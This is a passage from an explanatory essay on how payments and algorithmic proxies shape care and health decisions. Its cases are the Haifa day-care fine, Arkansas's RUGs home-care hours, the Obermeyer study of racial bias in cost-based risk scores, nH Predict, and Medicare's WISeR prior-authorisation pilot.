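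Two reviews published in 2013 came to different conclusions. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, writing in *Science*, found that nearly all rewards tested on real donations increased the number of donors. Claudia Niza and colleagues combined seven studies and found no clear effect. Their best estimate was that incentives multiplied the odds of donating by 1.22, but the plausible range was 0.91 to 1.63, which includes both a small fall and a large rise. Titmuss was probably wrong to expect rewards to shrink the supply in general. The reviews provide less evidence about regular cash payment, because many of the rewards were gifts such as T-shirts and gift cards, which a donor can take as thanks.

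### Relational models and taboo trade-offs

The anthropologist Alan Fiske has a theory of why a small payment can change what an act means. He argued in the early 1990s that people everywhere organise their dealings with one another by four basic models, each of which requires them to keep track of something different.

| Model | Rule | What people keep track of | Example at a day-care centre |
|---|---|---|---|
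| Communal sharing | Give what is needed, without counting | Who belongs to the group | A teacher waits because a child can't be left alone |
| Authority ranking | Those of higher rank decide and protect | Who ranks above whom | A manager orders parents to be on time |
| Equality matching | Return favours evenly | Who owes how much | Two parents take turns to collect each other's children |
| Market pricing | Exchange in proportion to value | Ratios between unlike things | A parent pays 10 shekels for extra time |

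Market pricing includes any reasoning that puts unlike things on a common scale, such as a comparison of costs and benefits, even when no money is involved. Most relationships combine several models, and a single act can belong to more than one. In Haifa, the manager invoked rank by issuing a notice that mentioned the approval of a day-care authority, but if the purchase explanation is right, parents read the notice as a price list.

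Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, apply a related framework to chatbots. Their example is a chatbot that declines to talk about a user's loneliness and changes the subject. This would be a fault in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

In 1997 Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock used the four models to explain why some bargains cause outrage. They called a trade-off taboo when it puts a price on something that people treat under another model, such as a friendship, a vote or a child. Their idea is close to Walzer's, and their subtitle borrowed his phrase "spheres of justice", but they treated people's reactions as something to measure.

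In an experiment published in 2000, Tetlock and several colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. In another version, he had only one liver and had to choose between two boys. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants thought better of him if he took his time choosing between the two boys, but worse of him if he hesitated between Johnny and the money, even if he chose to save Johnny.

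The experiment explains why a price can offend people, but such strong feelings don't make their judgment correct. Hospitals have limited budgets, and $1 million could save other children. People accept the same decision far more easily when it is described as a choice between Johnny and those children, though the sums are identical.

### Payment and affection in care work

The idea that payment always replaces affection is hard to reconcile with ordinary day care. Parents at the Haifa centres were already paying 1,400 shekels a month, which by that reasoning should have left little affection to lose, but no one suggests that the fee stopped teachers from being kind or parents from being considerate.

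The sociologist Viviana Zelizer calls that theory "hostile worlds", the belief that intimacy and commerce contaminate each other. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) she describes how people constantly mix the two and work hard to match each payment to the relationship. A father gives his daughter pocket money, a divorced couple negotiate support, and an elderly woman pays a niece who moves in to nurse her. People care whether such a payment is a wage, a gift or an allowance, because each suits a different relationship. On this view, the Haifa fine caused trouble because it was poorly suited to the relationship between parents and teachers. Parents also spend money on Christmas presents for teachers, but few would take giving one as permission to be late.

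The economists Nancy Folbre and Julie Nelson made a similar argument about pay in their essay *For Love or Money – Or Both?* (2000). As women moved into paid jobs, much of the care that families had provided at home became paid work. Folbre and Nelson thought this was risky because buyers find it hard to judge the quality of care, and a firm under pressure may cut the parts no one sees. But they rejected the idea that a carer who works for money can't also care about the person. They drew on research by the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that payment tends to weaken people's own motives when they see it as control and can strengthen them when they see it as recognition.

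A later dispute over nurses' wages tested the argument. In 2005 the economist Anthony Heyes argued that low pay could improve nursing, because only people with a vocation would accept it and higher wages would attract those without one. Nelson and Folbre replied that a person with a vocation may also have children to feed. Low pay drives out such people and keeps those who can afford to stay, who are not necessarily the most caring. Heyes's conclusion depends on an assumption about who applies for a job. The Haifa results don't support that assumption, because Gneezy and Rustichini studied a penalty for people who buy care, not the wages of those who provide it.

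### A fine that reduced lateness

In January 2013 the town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began to fine parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2015), in *La construction d'une sanction*, compared late pick-ups before and after the fine began, using the 11 centres that had complete records. The average fell from 58 a month in 2012 to 31 a month in the first five months of 2013, a drop of 46%. Compared with the same five months of 2012, the drop was 42%. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed. But staff had recorded lateness less carefully before the fine, which would make the true fall larger.

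The French fine differed from the Israeli one in many ways. It ranged from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, so a couple on the minimum wage who came an hour late owed €12, more than either of them earned in an hour. Parents had helped to design the scheme over the course of a year. In its letter to families, the town stressed that staff had their own homes and children to get back to. It also warned that a child could lose their place if parents were repeatedly late, without specifying when, so parents risked more than the fine. Deschamps and Pénin think that all these features helped, but the town introduced them together, so its figures cannot show which ones mattered. The children were also older than those in Haifa, and lateness was rare even before the fine, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

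The size of a payment matters. Deschamps and Pénin cite early research in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered to give, and larger payments raised it again. A small payment can remove a person's reason for acting well without providing an adequate new one. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would keep parents punctual, and mentioned American centres that announce steep charges, proportional to the delay, at the start of the year. At those centres, a fee may replace the norm entirely and still get parents to collect their children on time.

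The size of the payment alone doesn't explain why the Swedish women became willing again once they could give the same 50 kronor away, or why people in the laboratory worked harder when their fine went to the experimenter. In both cases the sum stayed the same but its meaning changed. A price seems most likely to displace a norm when the norm was the main reason people behaved as they did, the sum is small, and people can take payment as settling what they owe. It is less likely to when the payment expresses thanks or disapproval and the obligation plainly remains. A manager can find out which kind of payment she has created only by continuing to count late parents. In Haifa, cancelling the fine did not reverse the increase in lateness within a month.

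## A nursing-home classification used to set hours of home care

Governments that pay for home care have to decide how many hours to give each person. In 2016 the American state of Arkansas began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which grew out of a method of paying nursing homes, to make this decision. Nearly half the people in the programme lost hours of care.

### Paying nursing homes for the residents they take

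A government that pays nursing homes the same daily rate for every resident rewards them for turning away the people who need the most help. If it pays whatever each home spends, the homes have little reason to economise. Researchers developed RUGs in the early 1980s. As *Development of a case-mix funding system for adults* describes, two big American public health programmes, Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes), came to use RUGs to set nursing-home payments in advance. Medicare replaced them with another payment model in October 2019.

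To form the groups, researchers timed staff as they looked after residents and costed the time. They then searched for characteristics, such as needing help to eat, that sorted residents into groups with similar costs. Each group has a weight, called a case-mix index:

w = average cost of care in the group / average cost of care for all residents

Suppose the average resident costs $100 a day to look after and the average member of one group costs $140. The group's weight is then 1.4, so a home receives 1.4 times the base rate for each member and no longer loses money by admitting them. Some members will cost $120 and others $160, but in a large home these differences mostly cancel out.

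Researchers later made a version for people who live at home. It draws on more than 60 items from a questionnaire by interRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. According to *Comparing the case-mix of frail older people at home*, it has 23 groups within seven categories in a fixed order, including "extensive services", "clinically complex" and "impaired cognition". *Signs of Inequality*, a study of home care in several European countries, used weights from a large sample of clients in Ontario. The weights ranged from 0.49 for the lightest group to 5.15 for the heaviest.

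Researchers had adjusted the nursing-home classification for people living at home. Arkansas's innovation was to use the groups to set each person's hours of care. Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke (2023), in *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care*, write that such systems are usually used to plan care, set payment rates and predict how many staff a service will need. They thought that even a move from ordinary home care to care after a hospital stay required a new test, and they ran one on 1,680 episodes of care in Ontario.

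### From answers to hours

The Arkansas programme, ARChoices, serves adults whose disabilities would qualify them for a nursing home. The state put the average total cost per person at about $18,000 a year in the programme and $50,000 in an institution. Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented people who lost hours, gives these figures in *ARChoices*, along with a history of how the state set hours before 2019. The last row of the table comes from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In-home care changes OK'd by lawmakers*.

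| Period | Assessment | How the state set hours | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | About 30 questions | A nurse decided | 48 or 56 hours a week, depending on the programme |
| 2013–2015 | More than 280 questions | A nurse decided | The same |
| 2016–2018 | More than 280 questions | An algorithm chose one of 23 groups, each with fixed hours | 81 hours a week |
| From 2019 | Tasks the person needs help with | Assessors added up minutes for each task | $5,000, $20,000 or $30,000 of care a year |

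Under the algorithm, a nurse still visited and scored how much help the person needed with each activity, generally from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The algorithm used about 60 of the nurse's answers, along with diagnoses and treatments, to place the person in a group through a kind of flowchart. The group determined the number of hours of care, which the nurse could not change. For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on one item reduced care by dozens of hours a month.

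Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. An aide came in the morning, at lunch and in the evening. After the aide put her to bed, Dobbs stayed there until the aide returned 11 hours later. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her that she would now get 32 hours a week. Her condition had not improved. The 43% cut reduced her care from an average of eight hours a day to about four and a half. She began to consider whether to use her remaining hours for trips to church or for cleaning her house.

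A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials pointed out that many others had gained hours, but they released no figures on the size of the gains or losses. About 100 people went to Legal Aid in the first year or so. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. People who lost hours were the ones with a reason to seek a lawyer, so that range can't represent the whole programme, but it suggests that some of the most disabled people lost a great deal.

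### Errors in the software

Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued the state in federal court, and her trial in October 2016 revealed the first error. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had worked on these classifications since the 1980s, testified about how the algorithm worked. Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked him to work out her group from her answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state promised to restore her hours.

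The software company had installed a version that ignored diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, but he considered the choice of version marginal and would not call it an error. New York used the same version. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which nobody defended. That mistake produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. Officials discovered it at about the time Dobbs got her hours back during an appeal, so it may account for part of her cut.

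Ordinary appeals had not exposed either problem. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. An appeal is hard to argue when no one can explain the decision. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* adds that winning an appeal does not change the algorithm, so the next person has to fight the same error.

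### Average use and individual need

Even if the software had worked correctly, it would have given each person the hours the state had set for their group, and people in the same group differ a good deal in how much care they use. *Signs of Inequality* cites earlier research in which the 23 groups explained between 37.3% and 43.5% of the variation in care use.

Suppose that clients' weekly hours have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 hours, and that the groups explain 40% of the variance. The typical distance from the average inside a group is then

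10 × √(1 − 0.40) ≈ 7.7 hours

Knowing someone's group therefore narrows the uncertainty about their hours by less than a quarter. For an agency with 100 clients, the typical error in the average is only 7.7 / √100, or about 0.8 hours per client, if the clients' differences from their group averages are unrelated to one another. So the groups can be accurate enough for paying an agency but far too rough for deciding how long an aide should stay with Dobbs.

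Past use can also understate need. If a group had too little help when researchers measured its care, the group's average will be too low, and a state that adopts the average will repeat the shortage. Health systems that use medical spending to measure need have the same problem. Another problem is that the Ontario weights count unpaid help from relatives as well as paid care. Two people with the same disabilities may need the same total help, but one who lives with a daughter needs fewer paid hours than one who lives alone.

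The setting also affects how many hours of care a person needs. In a nursing home, a resident who needs the toilet at 3 a.m. can call someone who is already in the building. The help may take ten minutes in either place, but a person living at home needs an aide to be there.

### A budget decided in advance

A case-mix weight is a ratio, so it can't determine how many hours anyone should get. A state that used the weights directly would calculate

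hours = B × w

where B is the average number of hours it is willing to fund. If B is 20, a person with a weight of 2 gets 40 hours. If the state lowers B to 15, the same person gets 30, although nothing about their disability has changed. Better measurement would not tell the state what B should be, because that depends on how much it will spend on care rather than on other things.

Arkansas set the hours for each group itself. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those hours. The state's rule, reproduced in Justia's *Arkansas Administrative Code*, nonetheless tied each person's limit to the "assessed level of need". It allowed up to 81 hours a week at the highest level, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that many, and most recipients were limited to fewer than 40. De Liban said nurses told clients the computer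 was responsible, which was true of the sorting but not of the hours attached to each group. *Development of a case-mix funding system for adults* argues more generally that such systems can inform how money is allocated but are no substitute for political judgment.

### The case for a common scale

Arkansas officials called the algorithm more objective than the nurses, whose discretion they thought invited favouritism. Their concern was reasonable, because if one nurse gives 50 hours and another gives 30 to someone with the same disabilities in the next county, the second person may never learn of it. A common scale would treat them alike. Fries also argued that a state with limited money does better to divide it by a research-based method, and that whether everyone should get more care is a separate question.

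But the state did not produce evidence that convinced the recipients its nurses had been biased. A formula also gives consistent results only if people enter consistent answers. De Liban found people whose scores had changed widely between assessments although their condition had not. Fries said studies suggest this is rare. One assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee.

Federal officials backed the state. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, George Failla, an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote in a June 2018 email that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that Arkansas itself had combined an electronic assessment with nurses' judgment until 2016.

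Hours can be set consistently without a rigid number. Fries says he advised letting people already in a programme keep their hours or lose them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results. By his account, Arkansas ignored this advice. Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, publishes expected times for household and personal tasks but calls them guidelines. A case manager can allow more time for a particular person but has to write down why. Case managers therefore start from the same times, and a supervisor can read their reasons to see whether some are more generous than others.

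### The Ledgerwood litigation

The Arkansas lawsuits were mainly about what the state had told people, and much less about whether the groups measured need. Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy whose mother had given up her job to look after him, brought the first case with Jacobs. In July 2016 the judge in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) declined to stop the state from using its assessment tool. That November, after Jacobs's trial, he ruled that the state had not given her adequate notice, but he rejected the claim that its decisions lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning standards that a person could find out. Arkansas rewrote its notices and kept using the algorithm.

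In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, arguing that officials had not properly announced the new method before adopting it. They alleged an average cut of 43% in their hours. Midpage's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services* (2017), lists the harms they described, including going without food and remaining in soiled clothing. The judge ordered the state not to reduce their hours while the case continued. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November and agreed that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records.

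On 14 May 2018 the judge barred the algorithm for everyone until the state adopted it properly. Within days the state tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, and he found the department in contempt. Officials then said they had no lawful way to award hours. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for care hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. Luke Mattingly, who ran a care agency, told the newspaper that the cuts had been wrong but that the freeze was also keeping elderly people from the help they needed to stay out of nursing homes.

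The state dropped RUGs at the start of 2019. Its new rules estimated the minutes a person needed for tasks such as dressing and bathing, and capped the yearly cost. This at least separated the estimate of need from the limit on spending, so people could see when the money fell short. But according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, 30% of participants were found ineligible for any care under the new system, and many lost their help before they could appeal. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over this (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). It also agreed that people who appeal in time will keep their care during the appeal unless they opt out.

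### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho built its own formula for the purpose, so its failure can't be put down to a transfer. The state used a "budget tool" to give adults with developmental disabilities a yearly sum for their care. In general form, such a tool calculates

budget = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the person, each a is the weight on that fact, and c is a constant. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, the variables and the constant, as Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D* (2015) summarises, and many budgets fell. ACLU of Idaho's *Class action complaint*, which opened the case of K.W. v. Armstrong in 2012, put the largest cuts at 42%. The first plaintiff, K.W., was a man of 30 whose assessed functional age was 15 months.

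The state's letters gave people a new budget total without explaining it, and officials refused to disclose the formula, which they called a trade secret. The court restored the old budgets while the case went on. The judge's *Summary judgment decision* (2016) recounts that the court then rejected the state's proposed new letter because it did not explain the reductions either. Evidence showed that Idaho had gathered badly flawed data, discarded most of it and built the formula on the rest. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes the judge's holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights".

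In a settlement that year, Idaho agreed to develop a new system with advice from participants and their families. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still has not introduced a fair one, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. Neither Idaho nor Arkansas could tell disabled people why their care had been reduced, although Arkansas used a classification with decades of research behind it and Idaho used a poor one it had made itself.

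### Checking visits and planning routes

States must also check that the care they pay for takes place. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires them to use electronic visit verification for personal care and home health visits funded by Medicaid. The system records the type of service, the client, the carer, the date, the place, and the visit's start and end times. States that fail to comply lose a small part of their federal funding. States choose the method, and a common one is a phone app that records the carer's location.

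Defenders of verification say it stops people from billing for visits they never made, which is easy with a paper timesheet. It can also alert an agency when an aide fails to arrive, which protects clients who can't get out of bed alone. For *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), the researcher Alexandra Mateescu interviewed carers and disabled people about its problems. Carers said they spent unpaid time correcting records and worried about their wages when the app failed, and clients said they felt watched in their own homes. Interviews like these don't show how common such problems are.

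Location is particularly awkward to check. The Arkansas Administrative Code allows aides to help people in their own homes "or elsewhere in the community", since the programme exists partly to let clients live an ordinary life. If an app treats the home address as the normal place of work, an aide who takes a client to church has to explain the visit even though nothing went wrong.

Software for scheduling carers involves a similar choice about what to count. Suppose an agency can save 20 minutes of driving a day by swapping the carers of two clients. A program that minimises travel time will make the swap, even if one client has to teach a stranger how to lift her. The agency can instead tell the program to minimise

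travel time + λ × number of changes of carer

where λ is the number of minutes of driving it would accept to avoid one change. The swap involves two changes, so the program will leave the carers where they are if λ is more than 10. The mathematics works equally well with any value of λ, and the agency can't choose a sensible one without asking its clients how much a familiar carer matters to them.

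## Predicted medical spending used as a measure of need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional doctors' appointments, to patients whose illnesses are hard to manage. This help is expensive, so the systems use software to decide whom to consider for it. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used model, which predicted what each patient would cost. Hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. The paper found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

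### Why insurers forecast spending

An insurer has to set premiums and keep enough money for next year's bills, so future spending is the right thing for it to predict. Insurance claims record past spending to the dollar. A woman with heart failure who rarely sees a doctor may well cost less next year than someone who goes every month, and an insurer that budgets less for her has made no mistake.

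The model estimated patients' total medical spending in the following year from a year of claims, including their ages, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not their race. Hospitals had some reason to accept this target, because the programmes were partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading models, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

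The trouble comes from what lies between illness and spending. In a simplified form, a patient's spending is

C = H × s

where H is the number of chronic conditions and s is what the health system spends on each. Ranking patients by C gives the same order as ranking them by H only if s is similar for everyone.

Suppose a programme has one place left. Ellen has four chronic conditions, but she works shifts and misses appointments, so her insurer spends only $2,000 a year on each condition. Mary has three conditions and sees her specialists regularly, at $3,000 a year for each. A model that predicts spending ranks Mary first, because she will cost $9,000 and Ellen $8,000. A model that predicts the number of conditions ranks Ellen first. Both models can use the same records and method and make perfectly accurate forecasts, so better data would not move Ellen up the spending ranking.

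### The same score, different illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Differences in how doctors record diagnoses can't easily explain this, because Black patients also had higher measured blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

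There was almost no such gap in spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, although they used emergency departments and dialysis more. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it did not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them, but could not separate their effects with the data they had.

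To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model in actual use would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded only later.

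### Changing only the target

A second exercise gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the quantity they predicted, then tested them on patients held back from training. The table shows what the top-scoring 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
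|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model was the best of the three at finding expensive patients, and slightly better than the illness model at finding those with avoidable spending. A hospital that checked only these figures would have seen little wrong with it. Yet predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

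Doctors made the final choices, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient with five stable illnesses may gain less from a nurse's attention than one whose single illness is out of control. The ideal target would be each patient's benefit from the programme, but estimating that requires knowing how the same patient would do with and without it. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients benefit most. A count of diagnoses can also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so it may repeat some of the bias in spending.

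### Replies and later audits

The model's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure measures an improvement in the scores, not how many more patients got help.

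Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The researchers offered other organisations free help removing bias from their models, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

Later work has focused on how to find such problems. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, an audit of models that predict which patients will return to hospital, notes that researchers still have no agreed numerical method for routinely checking models in use. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called AEquity to detect bias in the data rather than in the finished model. With any method, an auditor has to decide what to compare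 the scores with, and the model Obermeyer studied would have passed an audit that compared its scores with spending.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Insurers also use forecasts when deciding how much care to pay for. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide Medicare cover. Older members may need weeks of rehabilitation after a hospital stay, and UnitedHealth, one of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict to project how many days it will take. The tool doesn't predict the cost of those days, but the insurer pays for them.

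This kind of forecast could help a nursing home plan its beds. Using it to limit one person's stay is riskier, for the same reason that group averages were too rough to set hours of home care in Arkansas. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that managers at UnitedHealth told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average over many patients, it would leave more room for someone who recovers slowly. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

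The families of two members who had died sued the company in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that he let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. The case therefore depends more on what the company promised its members than on how accurate its forecasts were.

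In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. These cover how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgment, according to HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026). The documents may show whether UnitedHealth built the tool to plan care or to shorten it, but the order did not decide who was right. By August the two sides were disputing UnitedHealth's late request to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits lawsuits over rates filed with a regulator. The families reply in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline passed more than a year earlier.

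### Prior authorisation in six states

Private insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that doctors must ask permission before treating someone. Original Medicare, the version the government runs itself, has rarely done this. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began a trial of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, until the end of 2031. A private technology company reviews the requests in each state.

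CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the rules for a pilot covering non-emergency services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April 2026 CMS postponed two of the planned services, one of them deep brain stimulation.

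A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare then denies the claim, the usual appeal rights apply.

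The companies have to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, so a patient's predicted cost is not supposed to affect the decision. Spending enters through the companies' pay instead. Before adjustments for quality, a company earns roughly

payment = k × N × P × (1 − b)

where N is the number of refusals that stand, P is the average amount Medicare used to pay for such a claim, and b is the share of claims its ordinary contractors already refused as medically unnecessary. The company's share of the savings is k. Suppose that 100 refusals stand, that the average claim was $4,000 and that b is 3%. The savings are then $388,000, and a company with a 10% share would receive $38,800. It would earn nothing for approving a request.

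As safeguards, CMS holds back payment for up to a year if a doctor resubmits a request, and takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. It also audits decisions and pays less to companies with poor quality scores. These rules should discourage a company from refusing care when the doctor is likely to contest the refusal. They give less protection to a patient who gives up, because without treatment there is no claim and nothing to appeal. CMS then pays the company the same amount whether or not the operation it deterred was necessary, unless an audit catches the error.

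### The government's case on waste

CMS argues that Original Medicare encourages waste because it pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more. It cites an estimate that a quarter of American health spending is wasteful. In a narrower estimate, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare found that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure people, so refusing them may protect patients as well as save money.

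Previous experience gives CMS some support. When it required prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys, an evaluation found no harm to care as measured by emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths. Medicare's spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and CMS attributes part of the drop to prior authorisation.

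Skin substitutes are the most striking example of excess. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from KFF, a health policy research group, showing that average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. By then, skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Original Medicare spent nationally on services covered by the pilot. Much of this looks like a pricing problem, which Medicare can tackle without refusing anyone treatment. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* lists changes to what Medicare pays for skin substitutes among the government's other recent measures.

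### Results so far

The pilot appears to have reduced the use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining covered services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The new requirement is therefore the likely cause of the declines.

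These falls could be a success or a failure, because researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", as Neprash said. CMS says it may monitor patients' later outcomes, such as whether more of them need surgery or new pain prescriptions. Those outcomes would be better evidence than the savings of whether the care was needed.

Figures on refusals are limited. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a newsletter article critical of the pilot, reports that federal and company officials estimate reviewers approved 62% of Texas requests at the first attempt. The other 38% are not all final denials, since a doctor may only have had to send a missing document. Judging the pilot would require the number of final refusals and the number overturned on appeal.

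The evidence of delay is better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records, and Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's "denial patterns". In April, hospitals there reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

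Cohen writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (EFF, 2026) that the records also contain reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

It is also unclear how much protection the clinicians provide. The company in Texas says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care, but the software still determines which requests a person has to examine, and critics quoted by TechTarget fear that busy reviewers will defer to it. The doctors in Obermeyer's study had a different task, but they departed little from the scores they were shown.

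### The pilot's legal and political position

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The reason, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), is that the pilot affects the rights and obligations of patients and those who treat them. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled, and a temporary spending law keeps the pilot running until 11 December 2026.

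CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. *The Secret Plan to Hand Your Medicare Over to AI* (Wolf, 2026) describes an internal planning document that proposed extending the pilot to cancer treatment, heart procedures and emergency air transport. Delay is much more dangerous for patients who need those services than for patients who need the ones CMS chose to start with.

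## An earthquake aftershock model used to forecast crime

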